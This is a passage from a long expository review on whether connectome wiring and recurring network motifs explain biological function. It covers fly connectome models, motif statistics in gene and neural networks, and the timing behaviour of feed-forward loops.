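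These cells make up 17.7 per cent of all Kenyon cells but are reportedly the most excitable subtype, so they should make up a larger share of the active cells. Constrained tuning allowed only settings that met this condition, and under them the real wiring did worse than the shuffled wiring. Shared tuning had discarded most of these settings, because the model with the real wiring learned well enough at only 26 of the 105. Separate tuning also failed to reveal the poor result, because the real wiring scored best at low shares that the fly probably doesn't have. When Liu repeated the test with new settings and new shuffled networks, the difference between real and shuffled wiring changed sign again, from +0.12 to −0.07.

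### Why the failure counts against the model

Liu tested whether the fly's wiring really is worse than a random arrangement, using a more realistic share of α′β′ cells among the active cells. Imaging in flies suggests that an odour activates about 30 per cent of α′β′ cells, 10 per cent of a second subtype and 7 per cent of a third. The three subtypes have 917, 1,771 and 2,489 cells, so about 275, 177 and 174 would be active, and α′β′ cells would make up 44 per cent of the active total.

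At shares near this value, the model with the real wiring met the standard for learning at only 1 of 120 settings. Its final score was 51 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Real flies learn odours with this wiring and, if the imaging is right, roughly this mix of active cells, so the model must be missing something or have something wrong. Liu suggests that it may lack a form of inhibition specific to each subtype, that it may read out the α′β′ cells incorrectly, or that its task may not match the conditions of the imaging. The shuffled networks met the standard at about a third of the settings, but this shows only that shuffled wiring works better in a faulty model.

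This failure also casts some doubt on the dopamine result, which comes from the same model. Liu did not test that result at a share of 44 per cent.

### Models that nobody tuned

Another way to avoid the bias is to tune nothing. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) simulates 2,825 neurons of a fly larva, using synapse counts as weights and the same equations for every neuron. It compares this network with 1,000 edge-swapped versions. The swaps kept each neuron's number of connections and total outgoing weight, but not its total incoming weight.

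The overall strength and variety of the network's responses were within a few per cent of the rewired average, so connection counts and weights mostly explain them. The similarity in response strength is partly built in, because the swaps preserve outgoing weight. The exact wiring had more effect on where activity spread. When Therianos fed noise into the few neurons that receive input from outside the network, activity reached 20 per cent of neurons with the real wiring and 67 per cent in the rewired networks.

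Therianos made another 1,000 networks in which swaps also preserved the number of connections between each pair of cell classes. Activity reached 39 per cent of neurons in these networks, compared with 67 per cent in the earlier shuffled networks and 20 per cent with the real wiring. So the number of connections between classes explains the drop from 67 to 39 per cent, and finer wiring explains the drop from 39 to 20. Most of the finer effect was in the mushroom body, where the input activated 6.5 per cent of Kenyon cells with the real wiring and 95 per cent in the new networks.

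Therianos withdrew two other claims after closer checks. The lateral horn, a region that processes smells, seemed to have an unusually small role in the network's dominant activity patterns, but so did many random groups of the same size. In one simulation, the real connections onto the Kenyon cells spread odour signals over more dimensions than any of 30 rewired versions did, but the average of three simulations was unremarkable.

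The model does not distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and gives all neurons the same properties, so it does not predict activity in a living larva. But the spread of activity remained limited when Therianos assigned excitation and inhibition at random and varied the strength of the input and the connections.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested whether wiring produces behaviour in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons of a fly's brain and nerve cord, using the parameters of Shiu and colleagues' brain model, and connected them to a simulated body. In arenas with walls, the simulated fly reached 95 per cent of the odour sources, compared with 18 per cent when its wiring was edge-swapped. When the team disconnected the senses and replayed the successful flies' leg commands from a slightly different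 starting direction, the body reached 2 per cent, so the behaviour also needs sensory feedback.

The wiring controlled only part of this behaviour. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right and turned the fly, while the mushroom body's output determined only how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. When the team set that output by hand in a simpler arena, flies with rewired brains reached an average of 2.55 of three sources, up from 0.10. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring carries odour signals to the mushroom body's output and that edge swaps prevent this, but not that the wiring computes the route.

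The model is also slightly tuned. Shiu and colleagues used the real wiring to set the strength of a single synapse so that tasting sugar would activate a proboscis motor neuron. Using the same value for a rewired brain is a mild form of shared tuning. The rewired mushroom body was almost silent, and nobody checked whether stronger synapses would have restored its activity.

Outside the body, the team also tested 15 pathways with known roles. Seven carried a signal with the real wiring, failed when rewired and matched the animal's behaviour. Whether a signal got through depended largely on how much of the target neuron's input the pathway supplied. Pathways that supplied about 2 per cent or more carried the signal, at least with strong enough stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03 per cent or less did not. The neuron that triggers the escape jump failed to activate the jump muscle's motor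 neuron, because in the fly the two communicate largely through gap junctions, which the map doesn't include.

### One wiring, fifty mechanisms

All these comparisons test whether wiring matters to a result. Explaining how a circuit produces the result is a further step, and models with identical wiring can support different explanations. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this on the 50 trained versions of the fly visual model. Silencing the output of the motion detectors T4 and T5 nearly abolished the estimate of motion in 40 versions. Eight kept part of the ability, and two still got at least six of eight test clips right. Dhawan then searched each version for a small set of cell types that would preserve most of its T4 and T5 direction preferences. The search succeeded in 25 of the 50 versions, and the sets differed between versions. A researcher who had studied only one version could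 have reported any of these results as the circuit's mechanism.

The answer also depended on how Dhawan removed a connection. One can replace its signal with zero or with its average during other film clips. A fast method for estimating each connection's importance agreed well with the measured effects when the estimate and the test used the same replacement (rank correlation 0.87), but poorly when the estimate used zero and the test used the average (0.13).

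Replacing a signal with its average during the same clip was worse. In 16 of 20 searches, it produced tiny circuits, typically of four or five connections, that seemed to be enough for the behaviour. Only three of these circuits contained a path from the eye to the output. The averages had leaked information about the clip into the network.

Dhawan also trained ordinary image-processing networks, with no fly wiring, on the same task. Like the fly model and real flies, they often got the direction of motion backwards when the moving pattern switched between light and dark at each step. Reproducing a fly's illusion is therefore weak evidence that a model works like a fly.

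### What a sound claim must show

To show that wiring produces a result, one should name the feature of the wiring that matters and compare the real network with one that lacks this feature but is otherwise as similar as possible. Each network needs to be tuned separately and with equal effort, and the comparison network should not start from values trained on the real wiring. The model with the real wiring must still do the task when its parameters match measurements from the animal. A claim about mechanism should also hold across independently trained versions of the model and different methods of removing a part.

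None of the claims here has passed all of these tests. The head-direction layout probably comes closest, but it lacks measurements of the living circuit that would show which of Liu's 400 settings are realistic.

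## Are recurring wiring patterns evidence of selection for a function?

Researchers can also use rewired networks to search a wiring map for unusual patterns without knowing in advance what to look for. Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute did this in 2002, first in a bacterium's gene regulatory network and then in many other networks. A few small patterns were far more common in the real networks than in the rewired ones. The group suggested that evolution had kept these patterns because of the computations they perform, and biologists have argued about this explanation ever since.

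### Counting the patterns

In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues collected the known connections between 116 transcription factors and 424 operons (groups of neighbouring genes that the cell reads as one unit). One pattern that stood out was the feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z. For example, the protein Crp regulates the gene for another protein, AraC, and both proteins regulate the genes for using the sugar arabinose.

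Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) applied the method to other kinds of network in *Network Motifs*. There are 13 ways to connect three nodes with arrows and 199 ways to connect four. The team counted how often each pattern occurred in the real network and in 1,000 randomised networks in which every node kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. For the four-node patterns, the randomised networks also matched the real network's count of each three-node pattern. Otherwise a four-node pattern might have stood out only because it contained a common three-node pattern.

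They expressed the difference as a z-score:

z = (real count − mean randomised count) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

The standard deviation measures how much the count varies from one randomised network to another. For example, the bi-fan pattern, in which X and Y both regulate operons Z and W, occurs 203 times in *E. coli*. It occurs an average of 47 times in the randomised networks, with a standard deviation of 12, so its z-score is (203 − 47)/12 = 13.

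Milo and colleagues called a pattern a network motif if fewer than 1 per cent of randomised networks contained it as often as the real network did. It also had to occur at least four times, with no nodes shared between occurrences. The table gives some of their results. They rounded the counts after calculating the z-scores. In the bi-parallel pattern, X contacts Y and Z, which both contact W.

| Network | Pattern | Real count | Randomised count | z-score |
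|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | Feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | Bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | Feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | Bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| Worm neurons | Feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| Worm neurons | Bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
| Worm neurons | Bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

Milo and colleagues thought gene networks and nervous systems might share two motifs because both carry information from sensors to the parts that act on it. Food webs, which carry energy, had mostly different motifs. The team suggested that motifs may work as elementary circuits, and that a feed-forward loop might filter out brief signals. Alon made a stronger, evolutionary argument in a 2006 textbook, which Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2007) quote in *The Essential Motif that wasn't there*. He argued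 that mutations keep changing connections at random, so patterns that are still much more common than in randomised networks must have been preserved.

This argument applies to less of the worm's wiring than one might infer from the z-scores. The worm has 125 feed-forward loops and the randomised networks had an average of 90, so even if selection explained the entire excess, it would account for only about 35 of the worm's loops.

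### Motifs in networks that have no function

Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) objected that neurons mostly connect to nearby neurons, but the edge swaps used to make the randomised networks ignore distance. In their *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, they placed 900 nodes on a grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. They tested this network against 2,000 randomised versions. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern were all significantly over-represented, as in the worm, although the grid had no function and nothing had selected its connections.

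To see why distance has this effect, suppose 900 neurons stand in a row, and each has a 20 per cent chance of contacting each of the ten nearest neurons on either side, and contacts no others. If X contacts Y and Z, then Y and Z are usually close to each other, and Y contacts Z in about 14 per cent of cases, completing a feed-forward loop. Edge swaps scatter the connections along the whole row, which lowers this to about 0.4 per cent. The original row therefore has roughly 30 times as many feed-forward loops as its rewired versions.

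In 1986, the biologists who mapped the worm's nervous system had similarly suggested that its many triangles of connected neurons might simply result from dense connections within neighbourhoods.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues accepted that a null model based on distance would be unsuitable for gene networks. For other networks, they tested how a network's growth affects its motifs. They added nodes one at a time, connecting each preferentially to nodes that already had many connections. Feed-forward loops were always over-represented when the connections pointed from older to newer nodes, and under-represented when they pointed in random directions. Neither rule favours any pattern for its function, but a researcher using the standard test would have concluded that evolution favoured the loop in the first case and disfavoured it in the second.

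### The reply from Alon's group

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in *Response to comment on "network motifs"*, and Itzkovitz and Alon made the detailed case against a purely geometric explanation in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They pointed out that a network wired only by distance should contain many feedback loops, in which X contacts Y, Y contacts Z and Z contacts X. If three neurons are all connected to each other and each connection points only one way, there are eight possible arrangements, of which two are feedback loops and six are feed-forward loops. If both directions are equally likely, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, whatever the exact effect of distance. In the worm the ratio is about 22 to one, and if one counts only connections with at least five synapses, there are no feedback loops.

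The worm may have far more feed-forward loops than feedback loops because most of its connections point the same way, carrying signals from sensory neurons, generally in the head, to motor neurons. If neurons lie along a line and a share r of the connections point in one direction, the share of triangles that are feedback loops is r(1 − r). This share falls from a quarter when r is 0.5 to about one in 21 when r is 0.95, which gives 20 feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, close to the worm's ratio. Itzkovitz and Alon acknowledge that a strongly one-way model resembles the full worm network on this ratio and two others. But the worm has many pairs of neurons that connect to each other in both directions, and such a model produces hardly any. The model also fails to match the network of strong connections. They concluded that biological function must have shaped the wiring as well.

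The reply gives good reason to think that distance alone does not explain the worm's wiring. Later work on larger brains supports this. *Combined topological and spatial constraints are required to capture the structure* (2024) compared connectomes of the fly, mouse and human with maps of which neurons touch. Physical constraints strongly shaped the wiring but did not explain all of it.

However, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues offered their grid as an illustration, not as a realistic model of the worm. Their main point was that a network can fail the randomisation test without any selection for its motifs, and the reply does not refute this. Concluding that selection must be responsible because one geometric model failed repeats the mistake with a better null model, since processes other than geometry and selection also shape networks.

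The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether a pattern is over-represented, which depends on the wiring map and the null model. The second is whether selection for a function explains the excess, which is a question about the network's history and cannot be settled by counting patterns alone. It would also be a mistake to dismiss a pattern because it is not over-represented, since, as Milo and colleagues noted, it can still be important to the network.

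### Mutation and drift

The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that mutation and genetic drift can produce the patterns seen in gene networks. Drift is the random spread or loss of mutations, including those that don't affect survival. If mutations create a pattern more often than they destroy it, the pattern can become common without being useful.

Gene duplication shows how this could happen. Suppose two transcription factors regulate a gene, and a copying error duplicates the gene along with the DNA around it. Both factors now regulate both copies, which makes a bi-fan. If a transcription factor X regulates itself and a gene Z, duplicating X gives two factors that regulate each other and Z. If a later mutation removes one of the two connections between them, the result is a feed-forward loop, ignoring self-regulation. Half of the transcription factors in Shen-Orr and colleagues'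 data regulate themselves, so the starting point for this second process is common.

Others had already tried to produce such patterns without selecting for them. National Geographic's *Waiting for the Electrician, or Someone Like Him* describes a Dutch team that simulated the evolution of genes and their binding sites and presented feed-forward loops as a side effect of genome evolution. *Information content based model for the topological properties* (2009) describes a model that derives many features of the *E. coli* network from combinatorics. In the version of the model network the researchers tested, the motif z-scores had the same signs as in the real network but were smaller. So processes that do not favour a pattern for its function can shift its count in the direction seen in the real network, though in this model they explained only part of the excess.

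If a wiring pattern formed many times from unrelated genes, duplication of a few original circuits cannot explain why it is common. George Conant and Andreas Wagner, whom Knabe and colleagues quote, argued that selection would then be the explanation. Repeated independent formation would be stronger evidence of selection than a high count, but a bias in how mutations create new connections could also produce the same pattern repeatedly.

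### Evolving the same function many times

Nobody can rerun a real organism's evolution without selection, but Knabe and colleagues simulated the evolution of gene networks both with and without it. In the first 80 runs, each cell received a repeating signal and had to produce a rhythm of its own, either a smooth wave or a series of abrupt steps. Populations of 250 evolved for 750 generations, and the team kept one network from each run. Another 80 runs had a harder task, in which two cells with the same genes had to produce opposite rhythms. In a third set, mutation and the mixing of genomes continued, but the team did not select for any function. This set is a better comparison than edge-swapped networks because it includes the patterns that mutation tends to create.

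Networks evolved for the same task varied enormously in their wiring patterns, though they should have had similar ones if each function required particular patterns. Any differences between the tasks were barely significant. Even when all the runs started from the same population, the networks ended up with very different patterns.

Each evolved network nevertheless contained at least one pattern that was significantly more common than in the unselected networks. To test whether the most significant one mattered, the team removed one protein's binding site from it and compared the loss in performance with the loss from removing a binding site at random. On the first task, a network's total error rose by an average of 45 after damage to the motif and 47 after random damage. On the harder task, it rose by 58 and 52, respectively. An unevolved network typically has a total error of about 200.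 The team found no sign that motifs were especially important, but the effects varied so much between networks (with standard deviations of about 67) that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. A longer version of the study, *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?* (2008), also reported little difference when the team damaged four-node motifs.

The networks were small and their tasks simple, there was no penalty for maintaining connections, and the counts did not distinguish activation from repression. Knabe and colleagues thought that evolution might converge on the same patterns if a task had one clearly superior solution. *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles* (Gorochowski, Grierson and Di Bernardo, 2018) describes another simulation, by Burda and colleagues, which gave different results. When networks evolved to perform simple functions,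 each motif that emerged had an identifiable function. When the functions were more complex, a motif's role made sense only in the context of the rest of the network. Selection for function can therefore produce motifs, at least in simulations, but it need not produce the same ones each time.

### Estimating all the patterns together

Even establishing that a pattern is over-represented is hard, because patterns overlap. If two transcription factors regulate the same ten operons, those operons form 45 pairs and therefore 45 bi-fans, so a high count may come from only a few evolutionary events. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (2020) showed that the usual tests rest on assumptions that can fail, including that the counts follow a bell curve and that different patterns occur independently. A z-score of 13 therefore cannot simply be converted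 into a probability.

Stivala and Lomi (2020), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, estimated the patterns together instead. An exponential random graph model assigns a probability to every possible network x:

Pr(x) = (1/κ) exp(Σ_A θ_A n_A(x))

Here n_A(x) is the number of times pattern A occurs in the network, and θ_A determines how much each occurrence raises or lowers the network's probability. The constant κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers look for the values of θ that make the observed network most probable. If θ_A is significantly above zero, the pattern is more common than expected from the other features in the model.

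If θ is −5 for a single connection and 0.7 for a feed-forward loop, a connection that completes no loop has odds of about 1 to 148, and one that completes one loop has odds of about 1 to 74. The second connection is about twice as likely.

Feed-forward loops were still over-represented in both *E. coli* and yeast when Stivala and Lomi took other features into account, but those features explained the scarcity of feedback loops. Shen-Orr and colleagues had also been cautious about this scarcity, because more than 80 per cent of their randomised networks had no feedback loops, just like *E. coli* in their data. The excess of feed-forward loops in gene networks is therefore probably real, but Stivala and Lomi call its functional and evolutionary significance "another matter entirely".

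The feed-forward loop's abundance elsewhere seems to weaken the case for selection. Gorochowski and colleagues found it over-represented in all ten networks they tested, including votes on Wikipedia, emails and air traffic. They suggest that it may serve as a building block in all of them. But votes on Wikipedia did not evolve to process signals, so the loop may have a more general cause, such as people's tendency to connect with their contacts' contacts. The ten networks also included the food web of Little Rock Lake, although Milo and colleagues had reported that feed-forward loops were under-represented in food webs. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of null model.

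Which patterns appear over-represented also depends on what one counts. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* distinguished excitatory from inhibitory connections and found 56 over-represented three-node patterns in the worm, including some feedback loops. With so many, over-representation is a poor guide to which patterns matter.

### The shapes of neurons

The most recent challenge concerns the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. A synapse can form only where an axon comes close to another neuron, so the shapes of neurons limit which connections are possible. Udvary, Harth and colleagues (2022) showed that these shapes predict non-random wiring patterns consistent with those observed in the cortex. Michael Reimann has used the same principle to build large model networks. He and his colleagues gave their conclusion in the title of a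 2026 paper, *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture*. Theoretical Neuroscience Podcast's *On the relationship between structure and function in cortical networks* discusses Reimann's work.

*Neuron morphological physicality and variability define the non-random structure of connectivity* explains why an axon that reaches one neuron is more likely to reach that neuron's neighbours. Neurons of one type may together reach everything around them, but each neuron reaches only part of that space. This part differs between neurons, and it has to be continuous because an axon cannot jump across gaps.

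The way axons branch can make bi-fans more common than distance alone would predict. Suppose that neurons of one type contact cells at a certain distance with an average probability of 10 per cent. If every contact were independent, an axon would contact both of two neighbouring cells 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose instead that only one axon in five sends a branch into their neighbourhood, and that such a branch contacts each cell there with a probability of 50 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but an axon now contacts both cells 5 per cent of the time. Two such axons therefore form a bi-fan with the same two cells 25 times as often as they would if every contact were independent. Compared with a null model that preserved only the effect of distance, this circuit would have a large excess of bi-fans, even though nothing had selected for the pattern.

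The researchers tested predictions from this idea in detailed simulations and in an electron-microscope map of real cortex. They also used it to design a simple random procedure for generating networks, and those networks closely matched the map's basic statistics and several measures of complexity that bear on function. There is therefore much less need for a separate explanation of each common pattern in the cortex. Selection may still have shaped the branches themselves, perhaps because of the wiring they produce, and a pattern that began as a by-product of growth may still contribute to a computation.

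## Does a recurring wiring pattern have a characteristic function?

The feed-forward loop might do the same job wherever it occurs, whatever made it common in gene networks. If so, a biologist who found one on a wiring map would know what that part of the network computes without measuring anything. Some biologists still describe motifs in roughly this way. *Network hypermotifs in biological systems* (2026) gives each motif distinct roles in processing information and cites experiments in living cells as confirmation. Those experiments are convincing, but the researchers who did them knew more about their circuits than how they were wired.

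### A delay in one direction

In one of the two most common versions of the loop, X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. Shmoolik Mangan and Uri Alon worked out the loop's behaviour mathematically in 2003. Suppose a signal switches X on at time zero. X acts almost at once, because the protein is already in the cell and only has to bind to DNA, but the cell still has to make Y. If it makes Y at a constant rate β and loses it at a rate α, through breakdown and through dilution as the cell grows, then

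dY/dt = β − αY

Y rises quickly at first and levels off at Y_st = β/α:

Y(t) = Y_st (1 − e^(−αt))

Now suppose the cell makes Z only while X is active and Y is above a threshold K. Biologists call this AND logic. Z then has to wait until Y reaches K, which takes

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Y_st)]

If K is half of Y_st and α is 1 per hour, the delay is about 42 minutes. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive and the cell stops making Z at once, even though plenty of Y is left.

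The loop therefore does not respond to short signals. A 30-minute pulse raises Y to only 39 per cent of its final level, so the cell makes no Z. A 60-minute pulse produces Z for the last 18 minutes. Short pulses in quick succession can still produce Z, because Y takes time to disappear. If a second 30-minute pulse starts ten minutes after the first one ends, Y starts at 33 per cent and crosses the threshold 17 minutes later.

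The behaviour reverses if either X or Y is enough to activate Z, which is called OR logic. Z then switches on as soon as X does. When the signal ends, the remaining Y keeps Z going until it falls below K, which takes

T_off = (1/α) ln(Y_st/K)

With the same numbers, the OR delay is also 42 minutes. The loop now responds immediately to the start of a signal and keeps going through short interruptions, although its arrows and signs haven't changed. Raising the threshold K from 50 to 90 per cent of Y_st lengthens the AND delay from 42 to 138 minutes but shortens the OR delay to about 6 minutes.

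*Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) traces the essential behaviours of feed-forward loops to both the difference in delay between the two routes to Z and the logic that combines them. The arrows suggest that the route through Y is slower, but they don't show the logic, which depends on how the two proteins bind near gene Z and affect its transcription.

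### Measurements in living bacteria

Alon's group tested these predictions in *E. coli*. A promoter is the stretch of DNA where the cell starts reading a gene. The researchers put the gene for a green fluorescent protein behind a copy of the promoter they wanted to study, so the bacteria glowed as the promoter switched on.

Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, studied the genes for using the sugar arabinose, which have AND logic. X is Crp, which becomes active when the small molecule cAMP signals that glucose is running out, and Y is AraC. When the team added cAMP, the arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, which Crp controls without a feed-forward loop. When the team removed the cAMP, the arabinose genes switched off without a delay. cAMP also rises briefly when the bacterium moves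 from one growth condition to another. These rises last roughly as long as the delay, so the loop may keep the arabinose genes from switching on in response to them.

*E. coli* swims with rotating filaments called flagella. The loop that controls the flagella genes adds the effects of X and Y, much like OR logic. *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression* (Kalir, Mangan and Alon, 2005) found a delay only when the signal stopped, as the equations predict. The genes stayed active for about an hour longer, roughly the time a cell needs to build a flagellar motor. In bacteria without the gene for Y, the flagella genes shut off immediately.

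A third experiment used an incoherent loop, in which the two routes have opposite effects. Crp activates the genes for using galactose, and it also activates GalS, a protein that represses them. The genes start at full strength and slow down once GalS has built up, which shortens the response. A protein that the cell loses only by dilution normally takes one cell generation to reach half its final level, but it takes only 0.32 generations if production starts at 2.5 times its final rate and the repressor arrives after the halfway point. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006), in *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, measured 0.34 generations for the galactose genes and more than one for the lactose genes.

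The galactose genes also took about one generation when the team deleted the site where GalS binds. This control is imperfect because GalR, a related repressor outside the loop, binds to the same site. But nothing appears to regulate the amount of GalR, so it is unlikely to cause a burst followed by a decline.

These loops are parts of larger networks, and other connections could have overridden the predicted behaviour. The flagella system has at least two additional feedback loops, and the galactose system has several. The predictions still held, which is impressive, but they cover three loops from one well-studied bacterium and relied on the signs and logic of the connections as well as the arrows.

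### The same arrows with different results

The galactose experiment also shows that a loop can lose its function without any change to its wiring. The team added D-fucose, a sugar that disables GalS as galactose does but that the cell cannot consume. With plenty of D-fucose, expression of the galactose genes rose steadily and took more than a generation to get halfway to its final level. Intermediate amounts gave intermediate behaviour. So when glucose runs out, the loop gives a fast, modest response if GalS is working and a slow, strong one if a sugar has disabled it.

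The bi-fan, which has two inputs and two outputs, is even harder to associate with one function. Simulations of four versions that occur in yeast, all with the same reaction rates, gave very different results. In one version, where each output had an activator and a repressor, the outputs copied the inputs. In another, both inputs activated both outputs, and the outputs appeared only when both inputs were on. When the simulation let either activator work alone, one input was enough, even though the circuit had the same arrows and signs. The order in which two proteins bind to the DNA can also matter, for example if one blocks the gene only when it binds first.

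Part of this variety comes from differences in sign, so it counts against maps without signs more than against wiring maps in general. For a harder test, Guet, Elowitz and colleagues (2002), in *Combinatorial Synthesis of Genetic Networks*, built gene circuits in *E. coli* from parts whose signs they knew. They put each of the genes for three regulatory proteins, LacI, TetR and cI, behind one of five promoters, which gives 5³ = 125 possible circuits. Two of the promoters respond to LacI, one to TetR and two to cI, so the choice of promoter determines which protein controls the gene. In every circuit, cI also represses the gene for green fluorescent protein.

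The team grew the bacteria with and without two chemicals: IPTG, which disables LacI, and aTc, which disables TetR. They recorded which combinations made the bacteria glow. They also sequenced 30 of the circuits and found 13 different wirings.

Two of these circuits, D038 and D052, had the same wiring. In both, one repressor represses itself and a second repressor, the second represses cI, and cI keeps the cell from glowing. In D038, the first repressor is TetR and the second is LacI. TetR normally keeps LacI scarce, so the cell makes cI and stays dark. Adding aTc disables TetR, which lets LacI build up and shut off cI, and the cell glows. If IPTG is also present, LacI does not work and the cell stays dark. D038 should therefore glow only when aTc is present and IPTG is absent, and it did.

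D052 swaps the two repressors. By the same reasoning, it should glow only with IPTG and without aTc, but it glowed only when neither chemical was present. This is partly because TetR represses its promoter at a lower concentration than LacI needs to repress its own. Although LacI limits the production of TetR, the little that is still made is enough to shut off cI. The team could not explain why adding IPTG then makes the cell dark, since disabling LacI should produce even more TetR.

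The result also depended on the host. In a strain of *E. coli* with its own copy of the LacI gene, D038 glowed unless both chemicals were present. A map of only the added genes would have left out the host gene responsible for this behavior.

Still, the wiring had a large influence. Replacing a single promoter turned a circuit that always glowed into one that glowed only when neither chemical was present. Guet and colleagues considered differences in wiring the main source of variety in their collection. Mutations caused some of it, but when the team rebuilt D038 and D052 and tested them in the second strain, five of seven copies of D038 and six of seven of D052 behaved as the originals had. They also found the reverse of the D038 and D052 case. D016 was wired differently from D052 but glowed under the same conditions.

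### Counting every three-gene circuit

Payne and Wagner (2015) simulated every possible circuit of three genes that are either on or off to see how common such cases are, in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*. Each gene has a table that gives its next state for each of the circuit's eight possible states. The three tables have 24 entries in total, so there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits. Drawing an arrow wherever one gene affects another gives 104 different wirings across these circuits.

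In this study, a function is a starting pattern of active genes together with the steady pattern it leads to, or a set of several such pairs. Every wiring could perform at least 12 functions, half could perform roughly a thousand or more, and the fully connected wiring could perform 28,990. No function dominated, and even in the fully connected wiring, the most common functions each occurred in only about 2 per cent of the circuits.

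These numbers are weaker evidence against the feed-forward loop having a characteristic function than they seem. The loop can perform 64 functions, as many as three genes with no connections. In the model, X has no input, so it settles into a fixed state, then Y does, and then Z. Each version of the loop therefore reaches the same final pattern from any starting pattern, and eight possible starting patterns times eight possible final patterns gives 64 functions. The loop's distinctive behaviour is in its timing, but Payne and Wagner acknowledge that they cannot study delays with this model. They also acknowledge that counting activation and repression as different arrows would give more wirings, some of them with fewer functions.

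They also asked how much a circuit's function reveals about its wiring. Of the 32,399 possible functions, 77 per cent could come from more than one wiring. But the number of possible wirings fell quickly when a circuit had to do several things. On average, 89 per cent of the wirings could turn a particular starting pattern into a particular final pattern, but only 42 per cent could also turn a second starting pattern into a different final one. Most natural circuits have to work in several conditions, so testing a circuit in all of them should reveal much more about its wiring than testing it in one.

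### Signs, logic and operating range

Defenders of motifs can reply that biologists can consider each connection's sign (whether it activates or represses) as well as its direction. A feed-forward loop has three connections, so there are eight possible types. In *E. coli* and yeast, two of these types, the coherent one with three activating connections and the incoherent one in the galactose system, are much more common than the other six. A biologist who finds a new loop in either organism can therefore make a reasonable first guess about its signs. The table shows how each further piece of information narrows the loop's possible behaviour.

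| What one knows about the loop | What one can infer about Z |
|---|---|
| Arrows only | X affects Z by a direct route and a slower indirect one |
| X activates Y, and both activate Z | Z may lag when the signal starts or when it ends |
| X activates Y and Z, and Y represses Z | Z may overshoot or respond unusually fast |
| Logic at Z, for the loop with three activating connections | The delay comes at the start (AND) or at the end (OR) |
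| Thresholds, rates and starting levels | How long the delay lasts, and whether it occurs at all |

*The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (2026) supports a limited version of this reply. It found that the loop's architecture typically determines whether Z's response is delayed or accelerated, while the size of the effect depends on whether the signal rises or falls. *Specialized or flexible feed-forward loop motifs* (Macía, Widder and Solé, 2009) had earlier presented a method for calculating how probable each response is, rather than assigning one behaviour to each type of loop.

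The last row of the table is the hardest to fill in, because thresholds and rates depend on the state of the cell. If another regulator already keeps Y above its threshold, an AND loop has no delay. Growth can also change the behaviour, because a faster-growing cell dilutes its proteins faster. Suppose the AND loop with a delay of 42 minutes is in a cell that loses Y only by dilution, and the cell starts to grow 50 per cent faster while making Y at the same rate. The final level of Y drops by a third, and the delay rises to 55 minutes. If the cell grows twice as fast, Y never exceeds the threshold and Z stays off. Real cells also change their production rates as they grow, so the effect could be smaller or larger. *Dynamical mechanisms of growth-feedback effects on adaptive gene circuits* (2025) searched systematically for three-gene circuits that stop working because of such interactions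 with cell growth.

Biologists would still need these measurements even if they had a complete catalogue of circuits. *UNified FramewOrk for reguLatory Dynamics (UNFOLD)* (2026) maps how structure and parameters together determine what three-gene circuits do. A biologist must already know a particular circuit's wiring and parameter values to apply the paper's measures to it.

### A function that requires certain structures

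The best case for a link between form and function is adaptation, in which a circuit responds to a change in its input and then returns to its earlier output even though the change persists. When *E. coli* swims towards food, it adapts by responding to a change in a chemical's concentration and then resetting so that it can detect the next change.

In 2009 Wenzhe Ma and colleagues searched for three-protein circuits that can adapt, meaning that they respond strongly to a change in input and then return close to their earlier output. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* (2022) describes the search. Three proteins have nine possible connections, including those from a protein to itself, and each can activate, repress or be absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. The team tested each wiring with 10,000 sets of parameters. If the input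 rose by 20 per cent, for example, the output had to change by more than 20 per cent at its peak and end less than 2 per cent from its earlier level.

Only 395 wirings, about 2 per cent, adapted robustly, meaning that they did so with many different sets of parameters. All of them had at least one of two structures. The first is negative feedback through a third protein, B, that acts as a buffer. In its ideal form, B changes at a rate proportional to the difference between the output C and a fixed value C₀:

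dB/dt = k(C − C₀)

B lowers C and keeps rising as long as C is above C₀, so the circuit can settle only when C equals C₀, whatever the input is. Engineers call this integral control because B adds up the past differences between C and C₀.

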